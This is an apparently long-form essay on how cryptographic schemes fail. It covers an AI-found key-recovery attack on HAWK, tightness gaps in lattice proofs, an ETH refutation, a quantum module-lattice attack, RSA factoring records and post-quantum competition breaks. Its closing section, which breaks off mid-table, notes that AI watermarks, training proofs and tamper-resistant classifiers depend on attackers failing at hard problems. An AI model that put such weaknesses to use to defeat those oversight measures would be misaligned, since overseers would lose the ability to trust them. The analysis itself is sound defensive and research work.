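In two dimensions, the secret basis might be (5, 3) and (3, 2). The public key then consists of the squared lengths, 34 and 13, and the sum of 5 × 3 and 3 × 2, which is 21. An attacker who wants a combination of the two unknown vectors with length 1 looks for whole numbers a and b that satisfy 34a² + 42ab + 13b² = 1. One solution is a = 2 and b = −3, since 136 − 252 + 117 = 1. This combination is (1, 0), one of the axes. For HAWK-512, the smaller size intended for use, the grid has 1,024 dimensions. Recovering such a basis is a case of the lattice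 isomorphism problem.

HAWK saves space by using a two-by-two table of polynomials as its secret basis, in the same kind of ring as Ring-LWE. According to HAWK's website, HAWK-512 has a 1,024-byte public key and 555-byte signatures, and signing takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer. Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, said in slides that the scheme had "dodged two bullets", referring to two known attacks. One works when the table has a single polynomial, and the other works in rings that differ from HAWK's in one algebraic property.

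A third danger was an unexpected symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew one nontrivial symmetry of the grid, expressed in terms of the public key, could halve the number of security bits. They did not consider HAWK affected, because nobody knew how to find one. In 2024, researchers had found a different symmetry that broke the assumption in HAWK's original security proof, and the designers had amended the assumption to exclude it.

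In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a way to find a symmetry that works. The method came from Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, and Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe it in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. It uses the reflection that replaces x with −x, as the first attack on overstretched NTRU did, but does not need a large modulus. Reflecting the secret basis gives a second basis, and a table of polynomials converts one into the other. Nobody can compute this table directly without the secret, but it must satisfy linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The solutions form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original grid, and the table is one of the shortest vectors in that lattice. Once an attacker finds the table, the method of van Gent and Pulles turns it into a working private key.

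Earlier attacks had used only one reflection, which replaces x with 1/x. A second reflection is available in every HAWK key, regardless of the generator's random choices, because it belongs to the ring. With it, an attacker on HAWK-512 needs to find shortest vectors in 257 dimensions, instead of the 452 the designers had expected.

| Size | Designers' estimate | Bound from the new theorem | Heuristic estimate |
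|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^80.8 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^146.5 |

The heuristic figures use the designers' method of estimation and nearly halve the number of bits. Both sizes remain impractical to attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work needed to attack HAWK-256, the smallest configuration, fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. Straznickas and Weis put the earlier figure at 2^62, and a different way of counting gives 2^74 before and 2^52 after. HAWK's designers had included this configuration as a target for codebreakers, not for use. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the released program recovers a HAWK-256 key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

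Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage fees. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the central idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. By then, HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review in two years. In its report on the second round, NIST had asked for more analysis of the isomorphism problem in these rings, while noting that earlier techniques seemed not to apply to them.

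The attack leaves the general lattice isomorphism problem as hard as before. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of post-quantum assumptions, describes it as targeting the algebraic structure of HAWK's instances. Falcon, a related lattice signature scheme that NIST has selected for standardisation, is unaffected, and the attack would not work in some other rings because they lack a second reflection. But HAWK's security relied on the isomorphism problem in its own ring, where the attack applies to every key.

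Other researchers were studying the same ring with different methods. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted two days after Anthropic's announcement, reduced the problem for HAWK-512 to 385 dimensions, compared with 513 in the best earlier proof. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that recovers the key in polynomial time if four number-theoretic assumptions hold. If they do, no practical key size would be safe, whereas the computation needed for Anthropic's attack still grows exponentially with key size.

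HAWK's keys would have to be about twice as large to regain the intended security against Anthropic's attack. The designers judged that doubling the parameters or using larger tables of polynomials would leave HAWK unable to compete with lattice schemes already standardised. They withdrew it from NIST's competition on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement. It had been the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates in the third round.

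## Growth rates and the key sizes in use

Most theorems about hardness are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as instances get larger. Users depend on how much computation it takes to break keys of one particular size, so HAWK's designers withdrew it over an attack even though the attack takes exponential time.

A method whose running time grows more slowly can still take longer at the key sizes in use. Suppose one method solves instances of size n in n^20 steps and another takes 2^(n/10) steps. The first runs in polynomial time and the second in exponential time, so a theorist would call only the first efficient. At n = 1,000, the first takes about 2^199 steps and the second 2^100, and the first becomes faster only when n exceeds about 2,200. If every key in use has size 1,000, a proof that rules out polynomial-time methods does not rule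 out the 2^100 attack, and discovering the n^20 method does not weaken any key.

### Proofs with a large loss

Regev's theorem of 2005 turns a program that solves learning with errors (LWE) into a quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in every lattice. The new algorithm has to run the program many times. If an attack on LWE takes T steps and the reduction multiplies the work by G, the lattice problem takes at most G × T steps. Cryptographers call G the tightness gap, and the security that the theorem guarantees is

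bits of security of the lattice problem − log2(G).

With a gap of 2^40, a lattice problem with 128 bits of security guarantees 88 bits for the cipher.

Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2016), in *Another Look at Tightness II*, estimated the gap for Regev's theorem. The number of runs grows as

n^(11 + c + d₁ + 2d₂),

where n is the number of secret numbers and n^c is the number of equations the attacker needs. The attacker succeeds for only one secret in n^d₁, and even then does better than guessing by only 1/n^d₂. They took n = 1,024 and c = 1. A cipher with 128 bits of security should resist even a quick attack that succeeds with a probability of about 2^−128, which equals n^−12.8, so they set both d₁ and d₂ to 12.8. The exponent is then 50.4, and the gap is about 2^504.

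The fastest known quantum method for finding shortest vectors takes about 2^293 steps in 1,024 dimensions. Even if someone broke LWE in a single step, the resulting lattice algorithm would take 2^504 steps, making it much slower than existing methods. Subtracting 504 from 293 leaves −211 bits, and Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that the theorem's quantitative assurance is "vacuous" at this size.

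Sarkar and Singha (2019), in *Verifying Solutions to LWE with Implications for Concrete Security*, found that this count had missed a loop in the proof, and raised the gap to 2^524. They also examined a statistical test that the proof uses to check candidate solutions. Regev had set the test's pass mark at 0.02, which works for all error sizes once n is large enough, but the proof then gives a meaningful bound only when n is about 400,000 or more. Setting the pass mark halfway between the two averages that the test has to tell apart, and using the error sizes of practical ciphers, removes this loss but leaves the gap of 2^524.

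Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, calculated how large n must be for the theorem to guarantee 128 bits of security. Even with a more efficient version of the reduction, n must be about 35,800. LWE ciphers designed for 256 bits typically use an n of about 1,000. The public key of Regev's cipher grows roughly as n^2, so the larger value would make the key more than 1,000 times as long.

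The number of runs explains only part of the difference. Even if we ignore it, n still has to be about 9,400, because the reduction finds vectors that are only approximately as short as possible. Finding these is easier than finding the shortest ones, so it needs more dimensions to be equally hard.

### The value of a loose proof

Designers of LWE ciphers normally choose key sizes as designers of RSA keys do, by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need, rather than by using the theorem. The theorem's defenders say its value is qualitative. Gärtner quotes Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev, who wrote that such a proof "assures us that there are no fundamental flaws in the design". They thought using the proof to set key sizes would be overly conservative.

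The worst-case reduction for LWE gives the strongest protection against failures like that of the knapsack ciphers. A Merkle-Hellman public key kept traces of the easy knapsack it was built from, and these allowed a polynomial-time attack, so longer keys would not have helped much. An equally fast attack on LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the underlying lattice problem on every lattice. But the reduction does not rule out a shortcut that makes LWE much easier than the lattice problem at a specific size such as n = 1,024.

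The defenders can also point out that Regev's proof included a limit on the width of the errors before anyone knew of an attack beyond that limit. The proof works only if the errors are wider than about 2√n. Six years after Regev published the theorem, Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found an attack on LWE with narrower errors. If their width is n^(1/4), for example, the attack takes roughly 2^√n steps. Chatterjee and colleagues wondered whether the tightness gap might be a similar sign of attacks that nobody has found yet.

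HMAC, a widely used method of authenticating messages, attaches a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. A proof for a closely related scheme loses about 80 bits of security with 2^25 users, messages of up to 2^25 blocks and 2^30 requests for tags. With the old hash function MD5, it guarantees only 48 bits instead of 128. Krzysztof Pietrzak found an attack showing that the loss from long messages and many requests is unavoidable for hash functions in general.

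The second example is an encryption scheme by Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin in which a person's email address can serve as the public key. Its proof guarantees less security with each private key that an attacker obtains from other users. Chatterjee and colleagues argued informally that this loss has no practical effect, because an attacker could produce equally informative keys without anyone's help. The gap in the first example corresponded to a real attack, while this one seems to come only from the method of proof. The size of the gap for LWE is not enough to determine which kind it is.

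A problem can turn out to be easy even when the reduction has almost no loss. In certain finite fields, built from the numbers 0 and 1, every discrete logarithm is as hard as an average one, and the reduction is tight. Researchers nevertheless found fast ways to compute discrete logarithms in these fields, which made all the instances easy. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has used this case to argue that worst-case to average-case equivalence does not guarantee security. According to Sarkar and Singha, he has also called the loss in the lattice proofs "gigantic".

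The disagreement matters most when designers choose between LWE and NTRU, which has no comparable theorem. Chatterjee and colleagues said the claim that newer schemes are safer than NTRU because of their proofs had "a flimsy scientific foundation". Gärtner also found the proofs a weak reason to prefer LWE. The result means that the theorem provides very little of the evidence for the key sizes of current LWE ciphers, but Gärtner stressed that it does not make those ciphers insecure.

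### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A new algorithm can also seem to threaten keys even though it has no effect at any key size in use. In October 2026, AI systems used an algorithm to refute one of the best-known conjectures about hard problems, but on any input a computer could store, that algorithm is no faster than trying every possibility.

The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula meets all its conditions. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2^n steps. A method from 1985 takes about 1.618^n, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. For 100 variables, this reduces 2^100 steps to about 2^69, but the growth is still exponential.

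Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It holds that there is some fixed δ > 0, possibly tiny, for which every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Refuting it would require a method that, for every positive δ, takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough.

OpenAI announced such a method on 26 October 2026. The next day Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input, generating about 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Both algorithms count the assignments that satisfy a formula, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. P versus NP remained open, because an algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still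 faster than every polynomial.

Beating every exponential rate eventually does not require beating any of them soon. A method that takes 2^(1000√n) steps would also refute the hypothesis, yet it is slower than trying every assignment until n passes one million. Cook quotes a simplified version of OpenAI's result by Shiva Kintali, in which the time for n variables and m conditions is at most

C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn).

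ε can be arbitrarily small, but C and c depend on it, and the formula does not limit how large they become.

OpenAI's paper does not state the input size at which its algorithm starts to do better than exhaustive search, but Szeider calculated it in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* from the paper's parameters and tests. The algorithm in the main text tries every assignment for all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix does the same for all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so nobody could write down a formula large enough for the new method to save any steps.

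The refutation is still important in theory. Many theorems show that a problem cannot be solved faster than a certain rate if ETH, or a stronger version, SETH, is true. One concerns edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. If SETH is true, no method for computing it is much faster than comparing every position in one text with every position in the other. These theorems remain valid, but they no longer give any reason to think that the problems are hard. Szeider noted that this affects every lower bound that depends on either hypothesis. However, people who compare long texts gain nothing until someone finds a faster method.

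Szeider's figures apply only to the two versions in OpenAI's paper. A later algorithm might become useful at smaller sizes, and the refutation removes one reason to think that is impossible.

### A quantum algorithm for module lattices

A month later, another asymptotic result concerned mathematics that people already use to protect their data. Rumours had circulated for two weeks that AI had broken a widely used cipher, and some social media posts falsely claimed it was RSA. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. One described a faster quantum attack on some structured lattices, and the other three contained results that support the security of lattice cryptography.

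The attack applies to certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Module-LWE, the problem behind the encryption standard ML-KEM. Anthropic had shared it in advance with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

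leaving out less important factors. Here n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, k is the rank, which measures how many polynomials the lattice combines, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k that the formula does not specify. For a fixed k, the exponent grows only as fast as log n. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

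If poly(k) were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the formula would give 2^64 steps for n = 256 and 2^81 for n = 512. An exponential attack that took 2^64 steps at the first size would take 2^128 at the second. Designers who enlarged n to regain security would therefore gain far less than they had expected.

The formula does not determine the number of operations needed at any one size. If poly(k) were 16 instead of 1, the number at n = 256 would rise from 2^64 to 2^1024. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature standard that also uses module lattices. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the estimate was far above 2^1000 quantum operations. The panel called this scale "galactic", a term for algorithms that are efficient in theory but need far too much computation to run.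 Older attacks on the same standards need far fewer operations but are still far beyond practical reach.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. Because k is part of the exponent in the formula, the favourable growth rate does not apply when k increases and n stays the same. FN-DSA, the standard based on Falcon, uses polynomials with 512 or 1,024 coefficients. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that all these sizes are much smaller than the attack requires.

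The result is still a concern. Practical attacks on structured lattices have mostly ignored their structure, as Ryan explains, and security estimates have assumed that an attacker gains little from it. With the new algorithm, a quantum computer can exploit that structure when n is large enough. The algorithm also continues a line of work that began with the attack on Soliloquy and later covered all ideal lattices. CIRG expected further improvements in the near future but did not know whether they would reduce the computation needed for an attack at the sizes in use. According to Martin, ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare.

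Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream ciphers that use unstructured lattices. It also reported no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, whether the lattices are structured or unstructured. CIRG considered this meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured ciphers. The panel advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards, preferably at the highest security level each application can support and combined with schemes based on other mathematics. Delay would leave people dependent on older ciphers that a much smaller quantum computer could break.

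### RSA challenge numbers

Public factoring records show that ordinary keys can lose strength even when the growth rate of the best algorithm's running time stays the same. The company RSA Security published a series of moduli as factoring challenges. These moduli have no known weakness, so factoring one measures progress against well-generated keys.

Until September 2026, the largest publicly factored modulus had 829 bits, a record set in 2020. PostQuantum.com reported that month in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record had been broken twice. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit modulus with the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit modulus with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

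The number field sieve is the fastest published general factoring method for ordinary computers. For a modulus N, its running time is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The formula omits some slowly changing factors, so it cannot predict how many hours a computation will take. It does give a reasonable comparison between two sizes that are close together. The ratios below come from the formula alone, and the last two are very rough:

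| Modulus | Work relative to 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | 2 × 10^11 |
| 3,072 bits | 9 × 10^17 |

A 1,024-bit modulus should therefore take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record. This fits Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors in data centres. A 2,048-bit key would take about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit key, which better software and idle machines could not make feasible.

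The asymptotic formula for factoring is useful because people have run the method at sizes close to those whose running times they want to predict. Nobody can do this for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, because it does nothing new on any input a computer could hold. The RSA factoring records needed no change in the formula, only faster hardware and better programs. These improvements weakened every key of a given length, however carefully its owner had chosen the primes.

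### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms, as Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*.

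The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the release, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The accompanying guidance told operators to remove several methods that the government does not approve for these systems, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. It suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve temporarily where operators could not yet upgrade. Matishak and Martin reported that the guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

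Anthropic and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", and were the ones the government's announcement had referred to. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name an algorithm or publish their methods.

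A weakness in the mathematics affects every key of the same type and size, however randomly it was generated, including keys made years before anyone noticed the weakness. Replacing a key with another of the same type and size therefore doesn't help, and no replacement protects messages that someone has already recorded. Debian's faulty generator, by contrast, produced weak keys, but people who used a sound generator were unaffected. Anyone could check a key against the list of weak ones, and a new random key of the same length solved the problem.

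Whether a longer key would help depends on how the computation needed for the attack grows with key size. For HAWK, keys about twice as large would have been enough. Against a fast polynomial-time attack, there may be no practical key length that is enough, in which case users have to move to a different problem. The companies did not disclose how the computation needed for their attacks grows or how much is needed at any particular key size, so the public cannot calculate how much security any given key has lost. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

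## How designers responded, and how often new schemes still fail

The ciphers and signature schemes described so far are well known largely because they failed, so they can't show how often new schemes fail. A better sample is a set of schemes collected before anyone knew which would last. In 2017, NIST posted such a set, the 69 complete submissions to its first competition for post-quantum cryptography.

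### The 69 submissions of 2017

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked which of the 69 schemes had been broken by November 2023. He counted a scheme as broken if a published attack on its smallest proposed parameters needed less work than searching for a key of AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys. Where the literature was unclear, he counted the scheme as unbroken.

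| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Some of the breaks came quickly. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) counts eight submissions with attacks by the end of 2017. The attacks on 20 of the 33 broken schemes were fast enough to demonstrate. At the other extreme, the attack on EMBLEM needs about 2^121 operations, which nobody can carry out. None of the breaks used a quantum computer, although the competition was for schemes that resist one.

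Bernstein calculated that a random draw from the 48 unbroken schemes would have done as badly as NIST's second-round choices less than one time in a hundred. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure, or that its choices attracted more attackers. His calculation treats the failures as independent, but they were not. One paper broke four of the ten failed choices, all based on the same kind of code, and another broke two closely related schemes, so the ten failures came from about six separate discoveries.

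The count includes every kind of break, and only some of them exploited easy keys. LEDAcrypt, the merger of those two related schemes, is a clear example of one that did. At its highest security level, an attack that takes about as much computation as 2^49 AES operations recovers one key in 2^48. The attack would fail against almost every user's key, but the ratio of work to success probability is 2^97, and the designers had claimed 256 bits of security. The breaks of BIG QUAKE and Round2 exploited the way the schemes used hash functions, which had nothing to do with their hard problems. The 48 percent is therefore too high as a rate of failure through easy keys. It is a minimum for the rate of failure for any reason, since some of the other 36 schemes may have undiscovered weaknesses.

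### The signature competition

NIST received 50 submissions to its later signature competition and accepted 40 of them in 2023, after checking only that they were complete (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*). The report does not say how many had been broken. *NIST's Post-Quantum Signature On-Ramp Process*, an undated article by the security company ISARA, counts 13 "total breaks" early in the first round. That is 33 percent of the accepted schemes, compared with 30 percent for the whole first round of the earlier competition. The two counts may define a break differently, but they do not suggest that designers had become better at avoiding failure. Most of the designers were also new to the process, as only 45 of the 262 submitters had taken part in 2017 (Regenscheid, 2025, *Update on the NIST standardization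 of additional signature schemes*).

NIST kept 14 schemes in October 2024 and nine in May 2026, and HAWK's withdrawal in July left eight. Four of the eight belong to the Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV) family. Of these four, only QR-UOV has kept its original parameters, according to a June 2026 review by Cloudflare. The designers of another, SNOVA, have repeatedly changed its structure in response to attacks.

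### Schemes that lasted

Robert McEliece published a cipher in 1978, the same year as Merkle and Hellman, and built it in much the same way as theirs. It uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundant digits to a message so that the recipient can correct transmission errors. The private key is a code whose errors can be corrected quickly, and the public key is a disguised description of that code. The sender encodes the message and deliberately flips some digits. The owner of the private key can correct these errors, but an attacker sees what looks like a random code, whose errors are hard to correct.

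McEliece's first key size is now too small to be secure, but nobody has published a practical attack on his choice of codes at larger sizes. Bernstein lists Classic McEliece, the submission that uses these codes, as unbroken. But its smallest public key is about 260,000 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM.

Several designers tried to shrink code-based keys by adding structure or choosing other codes. DAGS was claimed to have 128 bits of security, but attackers broke it in 20 minutes. An attack on the smallest version of RLCE takes about 2^42 operations. LEDAcrypt, BIKE and HQC are also compact code-based schemes. BIKE and HQC were still unbroken in 2023, so adding structure does not always lead to a break.

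UOV, which dates from 1999, has a similar history. Its signatures can be as short as 96 bytes, but the public key is then about 66,000 bytes. Attackers broke Rainbow and LUOV, two more compact variants. Against UOV itself, Cloudflare describes a 2020 attack that removed about 30 bits of security from a 128-bit parameter set, and a group of attacks since 2025 that removed about 15. Each time, slightly larger keys and signatures restored the intended security level.

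Looking only at old schemes that survived is as biased as looking only at famous failures. Comparing schemes within a family is fairer, and in both families the plain version outlasted several compact ones. But no known theorem explains why McEliece's disguise remains unbroken while Merkle and Hellman's was broken.

### Competitions and public challenges

Open competitions expose weak schemes before many people depend on them. Attackers broke 21 of the 69 submissions in the first round alone, and none of the schemes that NIST chose as standards is among Bernstein's 33. Cloudflare also credits the process with holding SIKE back for further study, because experts already had doubts about the extra points published in SIKE.

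The selection process also came close to choosing weak schemes. Rainbow was a finalist when it was broken, and HAWK had passed two rounds. Bernstein knew of no study that measured whether competitions choose safer schemes than other methods do. A large competition also spreads a limited number of experts across many schemes.

Public challenges, such as those for GGH and RSA, let attackers show that a method works at a realistic size. But a challenge may remain unsolved only because few people tried it.

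### Estimators and safety margins

Designers choose key sizes with estimators, programs that take a scheme's parameters and estimate how much computation each known attack needs. The results are imprecise. The designers of Kyber, now ML-KEM, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take 2^151 elementary operations, against NIST's target of 2^143, but said the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction, more than the 2^8 margin over the target. Bernstein cites a later improvement that removes almost ten bits from the estimate, but NIST has argued that the attack's use of large memories adds 20 to 40 bits.

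One remedy is to test the estimators. CryptAttackTester, which Bernstein developed with Tung Chou, runs attacks on small problems and compares the computation they take with the predicted amount. Another remedy is to leave a wider security margin. Cloudflare estimates that the smallest version of the signature standard ML-DSA has about 160 bits of security, and would like the same for UOV. A 160-bit version of UOV would still have had about 130 bits after the 2020 attack.

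Security margins work best against gradual improvements in attacks. The attack on HAWK-512 cut the designers' security estimate by about 69 bits, and no practical margin would have protected the Merkle-Hellman cipher, because the attack on it runs in polynomial time.

### Checks on keys and randomness

Known classes of weak RSA key are easy to screen out. Since November 2024, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, has explicitly required authorities to test for three of them: Debian's weak keys, the ROCA pattern, and primes that are too close together. An example of the last is 10,403, which is 102² − 1 and therefore equals (102 − 1) × (102 + 1), or 101 × 103.

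Very few browser-trusted certificates contain factorable keys, but this is weak evidence that the checks work, because most keys in these certificates come from servers with plenty of randomness. The checks also miss devices that sign their own certificates, and none of the three tests can detect a prime shared with someone else's key.

Chi and colleagues compared 226 million certificates to find keys that shared primes. They cut the cost to a quarter by dividing the keys into four groups and comparing two groups at a time. Their public data, from early 2021, still contained factorable keys from TP-Link, DrayTek, Netgear and other manufacturers. They released the software so manufacturers can run the same test.

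Standards for randomness address the cause. NIST's standard for random sources, SP 800-90B, requires testers to restart a source 1,000 times and examine the outputs. This should expose a source that always starts in nearly the same state. But random data passes through the hardware, the operating system and the program that makes the key. Chi and colleagues warn that sound components can still be combined badly, so they advise manufacturers to use hardware randomness and test the finished product. Neither step would have prevented ROCA, which came from a flawed formula for turning good random numbers into primes.

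### Hybrids

A hybrid combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. To set up a secure web connection, for example, two computers can run an older elliptic-curve exchange and a post-quantum one. Each exchange produces a secret, and the computers hash both secrets into a single session key. Bernstein (2026) compares keeping the older exchange to wearing a seatbelt.

SIKE provides the best evidence that pairing a post-quantum scheme with elliptic curves helps. An early experiment with post-quantum web connections used SIKE in this way. After SIKE was broken in 2022, an attacker who had recorded those connections still had to break the elliptic-curve part. Bernstein (2025) writes in *NSA and IETF* that using SIKE alone "would have been a disaster".

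Opponents of hybrids object to the added complexity and cost. The same article quotes William Layton of the NSA, who wrote in 2024 that the agency did not expect to support hybrids in national security systems. Bernstein replies that web connections already hash several inputs together, so hashing one more adds little.

A hybrid adds protection only to the extent that its component schemes differ. Combining two of the four code-based schemes broken by a single paper would have added almost none. Elliptic curves and lattices are very different, but a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve scheme, leaving only the lattice scheme to protect the connection.

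### Replacing an algorithm

A break causes less lasting damage if a system can change its algorithm through a software update. Estonia could repair most of its identity cards this way after ROCA, without issuing new ones. A device with a single scheme built into its hardware may have to be thrown away.

Even flexible systems take years to change, partly because a replacement has to exist first. ML-DSA was submitted in November 2017 and became a final standard in August 2024, according to Cloudflare's timeline. Cloudflare expected the first ML-DSA certificates for public websites in early 2027. Matishak and Martin report that an American executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

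While changing algorithms, most systems have to support both the old one and the new one. An attacker may then be able to trick two computers into using the old one, which is called a downgrade attack. The simplest defence is to disable the old algorithm, but then anyone who has not upgraded can no longer connect.

### The review group's recommendations

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) endorsed several of these measures in November 2026, when it assessed the new quantum algorithm for module lattices. It recommended hybrids and high security levels, as well as systems that let users replace a scheme quickly. CIRG has 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

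It also urged NIST and other bodies to prioritise standardising more public-key schemes with diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". ML-KEM, ML-DSA and the forthcoming FN-DSA all use structured lattices, so one discovery could affect all three. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

Designers of signature schemes can avoid a hidden trapdoor altogether. In FAEST, one of the eight remaining candidates, the private key is an AES key, and the public key is a known text and its encryption under that key. A signature proves that the signer knows the AES key without revealing it. The public key does not disguise an easy problem, so an attacker has no disguise to undo. But one version has signatures of 5,060 bytes, about twice as long as ML-DSA's shortest. The standard SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions,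 also avoids a trapdoor, but its signatures are longer still.

This approach does not extend to agreeing on a secret key over an open line, as Cloudflare points out for hash-based schemes. In Impagliazzo's terms, such key agreement is possible only in Cryptomania. Designers who want diverse encryption schemes therefore have to use different trapdoors, such as those based on codes and lattices.

### How much a failed attack is worth

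Estimators include only published attacks, and key checks detect only patterns already described. Hybrids and replaceable algorithms limit the damage from an unknown weakness but do not reveal whether a scheme has one. Confidence that it has none comes mainly from failed attempts to find one.

AI systems have made it much cheaper to search for attacks. An AI model found an attack on HAWK for about $100,000, only a year after van Gent and Pulles had judged the scheme's revised assumption sound. Willison (2026) quotes prompts in which the people running the model mostly urged it not to give up. The same model improved an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher, though Anthropic said neither result affected any system in use.

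Other searches have turned up smaller flaws. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a collection of tests on which AI models found a previously unknown way to recover keys from the cipher SpoC. The models also found an error in the security proof of KINDI, one of the 36 submissions that Bernstein had counted as unbroken. The error removes a reason to trust KINDI, although it is not itself an attack, and nobody had reported it since 2017. The benchmark's creators suggest using it to test new schemes before deployment.

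These results make a long record of surviving attacks weaker evidence of security, especially for schemes that only a few specialists had studied. They also make it possible to build a better record, if researchers report their failed attacks. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

The effort spent looking for weaknesses matters because finding none is weak evidence of security unless the search would probably have found one that was there. Suppose a scheme has a 25 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the rate at which submissions failed after surviving the first round. If a search would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If it would find the flaw only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 23 percent.

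Nobody yet knows these detection rates for AI models, and repeating a search may add less evidence than it seems to. Copies of one model share the same training, so if one misses a method, the others may miss it too. If every copy working on HAWK had dismissed the central idea, as one did, the scheme would have appeared to survive a thorough search.

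## AI safety measures that need an attacker to fail at a hard problem

Some proposed AI safety measures work only if an attacker cannot solve a hard problem in time. They include hidden marks in AI-generated text, records that prove how someone trained a model, and classifiers that resist tampering with their inputs. The general argument for such measures has six premises, and each has failed in at least one earlier case:

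| Premise | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| No efficient method solves every instance of the problem | Discrete logarithms in certain finite fields, which new methods made easy for every instance |
| Almost all instances from a stated distribution are hard | Even and Yacobi's first knapsack cipher, which was NP-hard to crack but almost always easy |
| The deployed system draws its instances from that distribution | Infineon's library, which built RSA primes from a formula |
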